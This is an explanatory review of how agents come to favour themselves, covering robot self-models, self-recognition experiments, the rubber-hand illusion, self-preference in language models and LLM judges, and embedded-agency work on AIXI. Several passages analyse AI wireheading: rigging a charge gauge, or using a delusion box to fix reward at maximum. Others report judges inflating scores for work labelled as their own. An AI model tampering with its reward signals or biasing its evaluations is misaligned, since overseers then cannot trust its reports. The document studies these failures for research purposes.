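|---|---|---|
| Charge of self | N: (10, 0); S: (0, 10) | N: (10, 0); S: (0, 10) |
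| Charge of the robot at the north charger | both: (10, 0) | both: (0, 10) |
| Charge of robot N | both: (10, 0) | both: (10, 0) |

Before the swap, N tries to get all the power for itself whichever program it runs, so someone who watched only N would think it was selfish in every case. But with the north-charger program, N starts working for S once it moves south. With the program that names N, both robots look after N. Only the first program makes each robot favour itself in both positions, and it needs no editing after the swap.

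Ismael and Pollock argue on similar grounds that an agent with wide-ranging personal goals needs something like "I". They allow that a description such as "the first type 17 robot constructed" would do if it were certain to pick out the agent wherever the agent might end up. But they say no such description exists for an agent that has to cope with unpredictable surroundings. A built-in description would also make the robot's perception fragile. If the robot located everything it saw relative to whatever fitted the description, and then discovered that nothing fitted it, it would have to give up all its beliefs about where things were.

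Chris van Merwijk, commenting on Skalse's post, doubted that an agent needs explicit self-reference at all. He thought two identical worms in different places would have different utility functions simply because of where they are. Another commenter replied that, by Skalse's definition, the worms would be optimising the same function through different actions. Who is right depends on what the worms do. If each tries to eat the same crumb, they are working toward different outcomes, and neither needs a model of the world that includes itself. So selfish behaviour doesn't always require a distinguished object. A worm's reflexes respond to its own inputs, and AIXI is selfish in a similar way, even though it plans ahead.

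### Valuing the object or valuing the inputs

AIXI has a perception-determined utility function, so it values its own inputs. Linda Linsefors pointed out in a comment on Skalse's post that two identical agents that learn from rewards will each pursue their own reward signal, and that these signals are physically distinct. Here too the agent's connections determine whom it favours. But this kind of agent values the signal it receives, whereas an agent with a distinguished object can value the signal's source.

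The difference matters if the agent can tamper with its sensors. Suppose our robot has time either to drive to a charger or to rig its gauge. Driving to the charger would bring both the battery and the gauge to 8. Rigging the gauge would make it always read 10 but leave the battery at 2. If the robot values the gauge reading, it rigs the gauge. If it values A's charge, it compares 8 with 2 and drives to the charger.

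*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's general version of the problem, in which a delusion box lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the box can supply a constant 1, and working without it earns 0.8 on average. If the agent thinks it 90 per cent likely that the box exists, trying to use it is worth at least 0.9. Not using it is worth at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, even if we assume that the agent would get full reward in a world without the box. So the agent uses the box. Hibbard says that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, but it is easy to see why an agent would use the box. He relates this behaviour to wireheading, a term from experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

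Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from what it has done and observed, and then applies its utility function to the model. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He uses this model to judge that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he also has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

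Someone who cares about himself can reason about himself as Hibbard does about his dogs. But the robot can do this only if its model lists the gauge and the battery separately, and if it scores the future its present model predicts rather than the belief it expects to have later. If the gauge were stuck at 10, the program would write 10 in A's charge column, and the robot would believe its battery was full. The robot leaves the gauge alone because it can foresee that this belief would be false.

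Hibbard supports his proposal with examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a similar result. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on a part of the state that its delusions don't affect, but if its utility depends on the reward signal, it has a strong incentive to adopt a delusion that fixes the reward at its maximum. The result doesn't rule out every form of tampering, because an agent that is still learning its utility function might tamper with the evidence to end up with a function that is easier to satisfy.

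Relying on a model also has drawbacks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that errors in the model will cause errors in a utility function that uses it. Hibbard's agent must also learn its model, so its designer has to specify in advance how to identify the things in the model that the utility function depends on. To identify a person, for example, the designer might supply a name, an address and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A selfish agent can be identified by its connections to sensors and motors instead, but the designer still has to specify what counts as charge or, for a more complicated agent, as welfare.

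The contrast with valuing one's inputs is less sharp if welfare is itself a feeling. A man who values only his own pleasure, and knows that a drug would make him feel wonderful, can't object that the drug would leave him no better off. His utility function depends on the entry for himself, but that entry records his pleasure, which he can change by interfering with his own nervous system.

### Why that entry and not another?

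The distinguished object explains how an agent can favour itself, but not why it does. The utility function could read any entry in the table. If it read B's charge, our robot would look after the other robot. If it added up the charges, N and S would both choose to share, because (6, 6) totals 12 and the alternatives total 10. These unselfish programs need an entry for the robot itself just as the selfish one does, because they also have to predict what the motors will move. Ismael and Pollock likewise think an agent would need "I" to work out what it can do, even if none of its goals were about itself. In Molyneux and Teller's model, every file, including the one on Cicero, has room for objectives.

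Using "I" or "my" to state a goal also doesn't make the goal selfish. Ismael and Pollock call even world peace an egocentric goal, because a person values peace in his own world among beings like himself. They may be right about how he picks out the world he means, but he could still give his life for peace there, as one of Armstrong's nationalists might for his country.

A robot may read that entry simply because someone programmed it to. For people, a commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* suggested an explanation based on child development. An infant first forms the concept of a person, a being with a body and a mind, which applies to itself and to others. It then learns through reward and punishment to care about itself and others, at rates that depend on how strongly it catches other people's emotions. Since people usually feel others' emotions less strongly than their own,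 they end up somewhat selfish.

On this view selfishness comes in degrees, and the utility function gives different weights to many entries. If N counted S's charge at three-tenths of its own, (10, 0) would be worth 10 to N and (6, 6) would be worth 7.8. N would prefer to share only if the weight were above two-thirds. The sketch is plausible, and it implies that people who catch emotions more easily should be less selfish. But the commenter offered it as an approximate answer after a quick search and gave no data.

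Another commenter wondered whether people's values are selfish at all. Perhaps people care about everyone's experiences but unconsciously assume that other people's are not quite real. Similarly, a robot trying to maximise the total charge in the room would behave just like a selfish robot if its table wrongly listed B's battery as unable to hold any. Once someone corrected the table, the robot would begin to share. Most people say that other people's pain is as real as their own but still favour themselves, which counts against the suggestion unless they believe it less firmly than they say. The commenter suspected that even neuroscience could not settle the matter without a moral judgement about which findings would count as evidence for each answer.

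## How does an agent come to treat one object as itself?

In the robots described so far, a programmer supplied the line "self = A". Nobody does this for an infant, and a robot can manage without it too. The robot's program already drives one set of motors and reads one set of gauges, but it has to discover which of the objects in front of its camera those motors move.

An agent can find out which object is itself by issuing commands and checking which object moves as commanded. Suppose a robot can see two arms, A and B, and knows that one of them is its own. It repeatedly tells its arm to move left or right, choosing at random, and records whether each arm moved in that direction. Its own arm matches the command with probability 0.9, because motors sometimes stick and cameras sometimes miss movements. The other arm moves independently of the commands and matches with probability 0.5.

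After ten commands, A has matched nine times and B five times. To compare the two hypotheses, the robot divides the probability of this record if A is its own arm by the probability if B is:

$$\frac{0.9^{9}\times 0.1^{1}\times 0.5^{10}}{0.9^{5}\times 0.1^{5}\times 0.5^{10}} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{4} = 6{,}561$$

If the robot started with even odds, the odds are now 6,561 to 1 that A is its own arm. Each additional match in A's lead multiplies the odds by 9. The method is much weaker if the other arm tends to copy the robot. If the other arm matched with probability 0.8, each additional match in the lead would multiply the odds by only 2.25, so nine matches against eight would leave them at 2.25 to 1.

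Perry could have used the same method in the supermarket. If he had waved at the man in the mirror, he would soon have known that the sugar was his own.

### Robots that find their own bodies

*A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (Gold and Scassellati, 2007) describes an experiment with Nico, a humanoid upper body built to the proportions of a one-year-old. Nico moved its arm to a random position about every five seconds and watched through a camera in its eye. For each object in view, the program compared three hypotheses: the object was inanimate, it was Nico, or it was some other animate thing.

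The program started with no information about how its motors related to what it saw. After four minutes, it had learned that its arm appeared to move about 73 per cent of the time when its motors were running and 11 per cent of the time when they were not. Inanimate objects appeared to move 2 per cent of the time. The program's initial odds were 8 to 1 that an object was inanimate rather than Nico. With the learned figures, seeing the object move once while the motors ran would change the odds to about 4.6 to 1 in favour of Nico.

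To recognise other people, the program reused its model of itself but treated the motor commands as unknown, so it had to infer when the other person was trying to move. The only structural difference between the models of "self" and "other" was therefore that Nico had direct access to its own motor commands.

Gold and Scassellati then placed Nico in front of a mirror. In all 20 repetitions, Nico classified its reflection as "self" after one complete arm movement. It also correctly classified Gold as someone else, whether he was checking his watch or juggling. This was not a full mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to find a mark on its own face. Nico put its arm and the arm in the mirror in the same category, but did not represent one as an image of the other.

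Other robots have relied on timing to identify themselves. *Self-detection in robots* (Stoytchev, 2011) describes one that moves randomly to learn the usual delay between sending a command and seeing the result. But *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) points out that a system that relies on such delays will fail when two agents have similar delays, as two robots of the same make probably would.

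A robot can avoid this problem by comparing its whole posture with what it sees. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, using a humanoid with 29 joints, filmed by a fixed camera in front of it. Proprioception is the sense of how one's own body is positioned. For each frame, the program received the robot's joint angles and the silhouettes of two bodies. It had no information about which silhouette was the robot's or what the robot looked like.

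Training rewarded the program for matching the robot's joint angles more closely to the silhouettes in the same frame than to those in other frames, because one silhouette in the same frame must fit the angles, while silhouettes from other moments usually won't. Within a frame, the program gave more weight to whichever silhouette fitted better. Favouring the wrong body could not work for long, because that body's movements were unrelated to the robot's joints.

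Chen and colleagues trained and tested one version of the program on 25,667 real frames of the robot with a human, and another on 9,000 simulated frames of two identical robots. On frames held back for testing, the program chose the right body 99.69 per cent of the time in the real frames and 99.50 per cent in the simulated ones, where appearance could not help. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model given the images and joint angles without special training, scored 43 per cent on the real frames and 62 per cent on the simulated ones.

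The robot then used the silhouettes it had chosen to learn a self-model, which predicts the space its body will occupy for any set of joint angles. Chen and colleagues measured how much the predicted body overlapped the real one, with 1 being perfect. The score was 0.902, the same as for a model trained only on correct silhouettes. When they swapped some silhouettes for the other body's, the score fell to 0.867 with 90 per cent of the silhouettes correct, 0.716 with 70 per cent and 0.107 with 50 per cent. Even mild errors made the model predict a faint second body where the other one had stood. The robot also used a model of its hand to reach for a small lamp, and came within 10 centimetres of it in 44 of 50 attempts.

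Both robots started with programs already connected to the right motors and joint sensors, and they learned which visible body went with those connections. Learning this is enough to fill in the entry the agent needs for planning, but neither robot learned to value that body.

### Moving the boundary of the self

If people also identify their bodies by matching what they feel to what they see, a false match should mislead them. Botvinick and Cohen's rubber-hand illusion tests this. *Individual Differences in the Rubber Hand Illusion Are Related to Sensory Suggestibility* describes a version in which a participant's hand lies in a covered box, with a realistic artificial hand in view 20 centimetres away. An experimenter strokes the same finger on both hands with small brushes, about once a second for two minutes, either at the same time or at different times. People tend to agree more with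 statements that the rubber hand is their own when the strokes coincide.

The average effect is moderate. In *Describe Your Feelings*, an analysis of 54 adolescents, the average rating for ownership was 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7 after synchronous stroking and 3.08 after asynchronous stroking. The timing accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings, leaving aside stable differences between people. But 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant neither agreed nor disagreed that the hand was his. *No causal link between changes in hand position sense and feeling of limb ownership in the rubber hand illusion* reports an experiment with 18 people, in which the effect of synchrony was *d* = 0.58 in one version of the procedure and 0.62 in another. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores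 vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.)

People also use evidence other than timing. *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference* found that 73 per cent of participants rated the rubber hand as their own before anyone had stroked it. This fits a Bayesian view, in which something that looks like a hand and lies where a hand might lie starts with a higher probability of being one's own, and the stroking then raises or lowers that probability.

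Suggestion may explain part of the result. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures of the rubber hand illusion* reports that participants can often guess that synchronous stroking is supposed to produce the illusion, and may then report or imagine what they expect. *Absence of reliable physiological signature of illusory body ownership revealed by fine-grained autonomic measurement during the rubber hand illusion* tested 37 people for involuntary bodily signs of the illusion and found no reliable ones.

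During the stroking, people also often misjudge where their hidden hand is and place it closer to the rubber one. Rohde, Di Luca and Ernst (2011) found in *The Rubber Hand Illusion* that this shift doesn't always occur together with the feeling of ownership. So a person's model of himself probably has several properties that different evidence can change separately, much as a robot could have the wrong position for A in its table but the right charge. A participant who feels that the rubber hand is his still doesn't think he has become somebody else, so the illusion changes what seems to belong to the distinguished object without changing which object is distinguished.

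### A triangle called "you"

People also connect themselves with things that neither look like them nor move with them. In *Perceptual effects of social salience*, Sui, He and Humphreys (2012) asked participants to associate geometric shapes with labels for themselves or other people, or with neutral labels. The participants then judged whether pairs of shapes and labels matched. Across four experiments, they detected matches faster and with greater sensitivity when the shape stood for themselves, a result called the self-prioritisation effect.

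It takes very little for a person to start treating an object as themselves. In the task used in *Cognitive and neural underpinnings of friend-prioritization in a perceptual matching task*, participants have a minute to learn, for example, that a triangle stands for themselves, a square for a friend and a circle for a stranger. A shape and a word then appear together for a tenth of a second, and the participant has 1.1 seconds to press one of two buttons. The pairings vary between participants, so no shape has a built-in advantage. Participants also have no earlier reason to care about triangles, as they might with their own names or faces.

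The effect replicates well in this task. In a study of 90 people, *Self-prioritization in working memory gating* reports average response times of 492 milliseconds for "you" and 554 for "stranger". On matching pairs, error rates were 4 per cent for "you" and 13 per cent for "stranger", a large difference (*d* = 1.27). "You" is a shorter and more common word, which might explain some of this. But error rates on non-matching pairs were about the same for both labels, so ease of reading probably doesn't explain all of it. In a study of 36 people, *Impact of Cardiac Interoception on the Self-Prioritization Effect* found that the label accounted for about 34 per cent of the variation in response times, again leaving aside stable differences between people. Participants were fastest for themselves, slower for a friend and slowest for a stranger.

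"Here" and "now" may have a similar advantage. *Immediate self-information is prioritized over expanded self-information across temporal, social, spatial, and probability domains* reports an advantage for labels such as "myself right now" and "myself right here" over labels for more distant selves.

The effect is less dependable outside the matching task. *It's not always about me* describes experiments in which participants showed the usual advantage when matching, but did not become aware of self-related patterns any sooner or find self-related lines any faster in a search. So people can attach a label for themselves to almost anything, and the label affects how quickly they process it in at least some tasks, but these findings don't show that they want anything good to happen to it.

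### Does favouring follow the label?

Researchers cannot convince an ordinary participant that he is someone else, so it is hard to go further with people. One line of instructions may be enough to do this with a language model, a program trained to continue text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) uses this method in a series of 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models.

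Lehr and colleagues' main test was a word-association task. They gave the model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all tended to put their own names with the pleasant words. But the preference disappeared when the researchers sent the same task to GPT-4o through the interface for programmers. They suspected this was because the model is told its name on the website but not through the other interface.

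The researchers therefore added a line of instructions telling the model either its true identity or that it was the rival. The table shows the percentage of answers that favoured the model's true name, so 50 per cent means no preference. Each figure is based on 240 queries.

| Model and comparison | No identity given | Told the truth | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 51.3 | 91.2 | 0.4 |
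| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 52.7 | 94.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | – | 89.5 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | – | 98.9 | 55.6 |

In three of the four comparisons, the preference moved to the rival's name. In the fourth, it fell to a level that Lehr and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. (Some values of *d* are above 20, mainly because the models gave almost the same answers every time, so the percentages are easier to interpret.) The pattern also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, which the models could not have had an earlier opinion about.

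Merely mentioning a name did not have the same effect, since "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model. Lehr and colleagues also concluded that the models were not playing a role to please the user, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased made little difference. But a model could play ChatGPT and still follow an instruction to be neutral badly, so this test does not settle the question. A version that used only pronouns such as "me" and "them" provides better evidence, because both models tested put the pleasant words with "me" even when nobody had given them an identity.

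The label also affected advice. Lehr and colleagues asked models to rate a job candidate who praised one model and was dismissive of another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which included ratings of security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option associated with their assigned identity. Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point.

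### What evaluators do with their own work

Researchers have also studied self-preference in language models used as judges, which score the output of other models and sometimes their own. This preference need not be a bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one may correctly prefer its own answers every time.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the label from the quality of the work. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, and did this 30 times. Because the elements were already written, a judge could not recognise its own prose. The same ten models then scored the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence.

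With no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The average advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They then matched selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled them either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points, whichever model had made the selection. All ten judges scored selections higher with that label.

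In a further test with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. The judges may have been applying assumptions about their own work rather than simply favouring it.

The evidence is mixed on whether models can apply this label themselves. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) summarises work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models could tell their own summaries from others' and that better recognition went with stronger self-preference. It also describes a study by Davidson and colleagues in which no model could consistently pick out its own earlier answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges showed stronger self-preference for outputs they identified as their own, especially on a programming benchmark.

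These experiments give good evidence that a model's evaluations can depend on which thing it has been told is itself. They give weaker evidence that the model prefers some outcomes to others. A model that writes "wonderful" after its own name has not chosen an outcome, and a judge that gives its own selection a higher score may just think that selection is better. To test for selfishness, an experimenter would have to offer the model options that benefit whatever is labeled as itself but set back its other goals, and see whether its choices change when the label is moved to something else. The ratings of job candidates come closer to this test than the word associations do, but giving a better rating to someone who praises GPT has little obvious benefit for GPT.

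It is also unclear what the favoured self would be. "GPT" is the name of a model that takes part in many conversations at once, not of any one of them, so favouring it might be closer to patriotism than to selfishness. Lehr and colleagues say that their results do not imply a human sense of self, sentience or agency.

### Why people care about this entry

Nico found its arm without caring what happened to it, so something else must explain why people care about the object they identify as themselves. Evolution is part of the explanation, because a gene is more likely to spread if the body that carries it protects its own future. Evolution can favor caring more about oneself than about an identical twin, even though the twin carries the same genes. A person usually has far more control over what happens to himself tomorrow than over what happens to his twin, so the same effort tends to do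 more for the shared genes when he spends it on himself.

An agent can come to treat one object as itself without starting from anything like selfishness. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* imagined selection among agents with random preferences and concluded that a utility function "with an index pointing to myself" can arise from preferences that contain no index. Inheritance also favours an index, as copying a robot's program does, because a rule that names one agent is useless to its descendants.

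Selection still has to work through some mechanism in each brain, which may be the learning described earlier, from one's own feelings and those one catches from others. Suppose stubbing his toe hurts a boy ten units and seeing his sister stub hers hurts him three. Avoiding the first accident then spares him more than three times as much pain as preventing the second, so he learns to take more care to protect his own toes. He would give her welfare about three-tenths the weight of his own, which in the charger example was too little to make a robot share.

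This would also explain why people care about their own futures. If the boy eats too many sweets, he gets the stomach ache and can learn from it, but if he gives them all to his sister, he may never see the result.

The account also requires the child to form the concept of a person first. Gold and Scassellati note that infants begin to recognise themselves in mirrors at about two, within a few months of showing sympathy for people in distress. This timing fits the account, but it is weak evidence because many abilities appear at around that age. The simpler ability to tell one's own body from others seems to come much earlier, so children may know which body is theirs long before they care about it as a person. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which infants of three to five months detected the match between their own limb movements and what they saw.

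Learning from rewards cannot explain everything, since nobody learns from having died. If people fear death more than their experience of pain would lead them to, evolution probably produced the extra fear, either directly or through fears of things that killed our ancestors, such as heights.

These accounts leave open whether people value their own perceptions or the object in their model that has those perceptions. Robin Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that natural selection requires only that creatures behave roughly as if they wanted many descendants, and only in the environments where selection took place. For most of human history, someone who wanted to feel well fed and someone who wanted to be well fed would both have looked for food. They would behave differently if offered a drug that removed hunger without providing nourishment, or a machine that made a second copy of them.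 Our ancestors did not have copying machines, so selection could not give people a definite selfish preference about using one.

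## What happens when the world is described as microscopic physics?

A robot can treat an entry in its world model as itself only if the model has an entry for the robot. A microphysical description has no such entry. It may list particles and their positions, or the values of fields, along with the laws they follow, but it doesn't group any of them into robots or people. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Dai contrasts a human who favours the object labelled "SELF" with an AI whose model consists of microscopic particles. He thinks the AI would have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself to be selfish. In some worlds, even a detailed description would not be enough for the AI to be selfish.

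### Two patterns on a grid

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At each step, every cell turns on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbours are on. The same rule applies everywhere, and a list of which cells are on completely describes the world. Some groups of cells keep their shape or travel across the grid, and a large enough group can work as a computer, so a pattern of cells could in principle be an agent.

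Suppose the grid is 100 columns wide and wraps round, so column 100 is next to column 1. Two identical patterns lie on the same rows, A at column 10 and B at column 60, and every other cell is off. Under the rule alone, whatever happened to A would also happen to B, so suppose random faults sometimes switch cells off, and one is about to destroy either A or B. Can a utility function of the cells' states assign higher utility to A surviving than to B surviving?

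Call the world where only A survives *a*, and the world where only B survives *b*. Let *T* be a shift of everything by 50 columns. Applied to *a*, it moves the surviving pattern from column 10 to column 60, which gives *b*. Now suppose that shifts make no difference to the utility function, so that U(*Tw*) = U(*w*) for every world *w*. Then

$$U(a) = U(Ta) = U(b)$$

The function therefore can't rank A's survival above B's, though it can rank two surviving patterns above one, or one above none.

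Taking the past into account doesn't make it possible to favour A over B. The shift moves A to column 60 and B to column 110, which wraps around to column 10, so the starting arrangement is unchanged. A history that ends with A therefore becomes one that starts the same way and ends with B. This is why the patterns have to be half the grid apart. If B had started at column 40, only A would have had a neighbour 30 columns to its right, and a function of the whole history could have favoured A under that description.

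A designer can break the tie with coordinates, for example by assigning 1 to worlds with a pattern at column 10 and 0 to the rest. This works only while A stays at column 10, and some patterns in the Game of Life travel along a row at one column every two steps. If A and B both move this way, then after 100 steps A could be at column 60 and B at column 10, so the function would favour B. The designer could instead favour whichever pattern started at column 10, but that is just a name for A, so if B contained the same function, it too would want A to survive.

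A pointer to "the pattern that contains this representation" works for both. In A's cells it picks out A, and in B's cells it picks out B. Let U(*w*, *i*) be 1 if pattern *i* survives in *w*, and 0 otherwise. A shift now moves the marked pattern along with everything else, so U(*a*, A) and U(*b*, B) are both 1. But U(*b*, A) is 0, so A still prefers its own survival. A selfish utility function can therefore treat every place on the grid alike, as long as it has a place for the agent. (Whether the symmetry makes selfishness unreasonable is a separate question.)

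The list of cells doesn't specify which cells count as "this representation" or where the pattern around them ends. The agent needs a bridge rule for that, which is a rule connecting physical states with an agent's inputs, outputs or identity. A's bridge rule might identify one block of cells as its memory and the cells along its left edge as its eyes. An ordinary robot can rely on such a rule without representing it, because its gauge connects directly to its program. An agent that predicts the future as a list of cells has to represent the rule, because otherwise it can't tell from its predictions what will happen to itself.

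### Why AIXI cannot find itself

AIXI doesn't need a separate bridge rule, because each of its hypotheses is a program that prints AIXI's observations. But a commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* argued that AIXI cannot find itself in the universe at all, because it is uncomputable. If one of the hypotheses contained a working AIXI, a computer could run AIXI by running that hypothesis. The commenter credited the detailed argument to Daniel Dewey, who had presented it at an internal meeting.

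In the commenter's example, Omega, an imaginary predictor, copies AIXI and runs the copy to find out what AIXI will choose. AIXI has many models of what the copy will do, and they are all wrong. Another reader objected that AIXI's programs need not model the copy. They only have to predict observations, and a program can include actions that AIXI has in fact determined. The commenter admitted to oversimplifying and agreed that AIXI's behaviour would depend on how the problem was specified.

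The objection is correct but limited. A program can store any finite record of AIXI's behaviour as a list, so AIXI will always have hypotheses that fit what it has done so far, but none of them would be right in every situation it might meet. According to the same commenter, versions of AIXI that a computer could run have a similar problem, because they would have to be exponentially larger than they are to model themselves.

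AIXI would have trouble even without this obstacle, because it assumes that it acts on the world from outside. It could predict that a falling safe would crush its computer and still have no particular reason to expect that it would stop making choices.

Naturalised induction is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study the most direct way of adapting AIXI to this problem. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its percepts and takes its actions as given. Their variant, joint AIXI, predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, so that the same rules can explain both. They write that people had usually assumed this approach would fail but had not proved it.

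Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn an extremely simple environment, where the reward at each step equals the agent's action, either 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the true sequence of rewards falls towards zero, while the probability given by ordinary AIXI's predictor never falls below some fixed positive number. However, the joint predictor's probabilities can add up to less than one. If they are rescaled to add up to one, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

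The failure is a worst case, because an adversary picks the actions in the proof. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong, not as a good design. They think more highly of reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can consult an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. With this device, reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it can be one of them. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

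Neither variant faces the problem of the grid, because each starts with a sequence that separates its own actions from its percepts. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's work on space-time embedded intelligence comes closer. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This model seems to Wyeth and Hutter to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

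### When "my welfare" disappears from the model

An agent may also start with a model made of objects and later replace it with one made of particles. Its utility function may then no longer fit the model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states it wants.

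Dai imagines the same thing happening to his household robot. A prankster upgrades its model of the world from everyday objects to modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model doesn't provide one, so the robot crashes.

The selfish robot's utility function in the charger example depends on the charge of A, but after such an upgrade its model would have no entry for A and no column for charge. To recover its goal, the robot would have to work out which particles make up A and which of their arrangements count as a full battery. Similarly, a person who wanted to state his own welfare in terms of particles would have to identify both himself and his pain.

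De Blanc's repair translates each state of the new model into states of the old one and uses the old utilities. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program looks for a translation that would let each model replace the other in predicting the results of moves and what the agent will see.

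In the best of ten runs, the program matched the left and right ends of the five new locations with the same ends of the four old ones. It matched the new second location with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and it split the new middle location about evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to be at the right end. If it had instead valued the four old locations at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new ones would be worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4.

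De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states, so the label "SELF" cannot simply carry over. This causes no problem in the corridor, because both models describe what the same agent will see when it moves, and each state is a place where that agent might be standing. On the grid, such a translation would have to treat A and B alike. The agent could look for something that matches a specification of itself, as Hibbard proposes for other objects, but any specification that fitted A would also fit B. Adding the readings from A's sensors to the model would distinguish A from B, but this means adding a bridge rule.

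De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors.

Humans have learned a great deal of physics and still function. One of Dai's commenters said that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them any harder to eat. Dai's explanation is that people keep their everyday model, along with the values that depend on it, and use physics when it helps with a prediction. He thinks this is clever because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles are pain or which are oneself, but he doubts it would still work in a future with unfamiliar kinds of minds.

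Another commenter pointed out that values about a person's everyday model are already, in a way, values about the physical world. If one physical process, *f*, turns the world *w* into an everyday model, and another, U, turns that model into a judgement of its utility, then the utility of *w* is U(*f*(*w*)). This seems right, but *f* has to be the process by which this particular person's senses produce his model, so it contains a bridge rule. It also has to produce an accurate model. If it produced whatever he would come to believe, he would have reason to welcome a comforting delusion, just as a robot that valued its gauge reading would rig the gauge.

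Too many translations may also fit. One reader noted that a translation could make the robot collect change in its old surroundings and still leave a great deal undecided. A man might translate "myself" as his brain, his body, or his body and his pacemaker. He would make the same choices under all three on most days, but not if a surgeon offered to move his brain into another body. Dai takes seriously the possibility that no translation is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary values.

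A commenter thought that discovering part of one's model was not real at all would be much harder to deal with than discovering it was not fundamental. A battery is real although physics has no special term for it, and most people would say they are real in the same way. Someone who accepted Ismael and Pollock's nolipsism could not say this about his self, though he would still have a body to look after.

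### Paying for a location in bits

If the agent must have a bridge rule, we can count the rule as part of the hypothesis. If the laws of physics take *L* bits to state and the bridge rule takes *B* bits, AIXI gives the hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −(*L* + *B*). In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel suspect that the bridge rule is longer than the laws.

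They argue that this may matter for practical learners, even if it hardly matters for an ideal one. An ideal learner could make up for a rule of a thousand bits after about a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions, but practical learners may do much worse. For example, an agent that has to guess a 20-bit password, and learns only whether each guess was right, may need about a million tries.

They also argue that an agent of this sort would reason strangely about its own place in the world. Before seeing any evidence, it would consider itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the bridge rules for the two are about equally hard to state. It would also be unsure what would happen if somebody threw a towel over its camera. "Every pixel goes black" is very simple to describe from the agent's point of view, so a hypothesis in which physics changes at that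 moment is only slightly longer than one in which it doesn't. And because the agent takes its own existence for granted, it couldn't treat the theory of evolution's ability to explain that existence as evidence for the theory.

*Summary of UDASSA* describes a theory named for its two parts, the universal distribution and the absolute self-selection assumption. The universal distribution gives each string of bits the probability that a universal computer will print it when given a random program. The assumption is that one should reason as if one's present experience were drawn at random from all experiences, weighted by this distribution. A short program for an experience might run the laws of physics and then pick out the right person at the right moment, so people who take fewer bits to locate get more weight.

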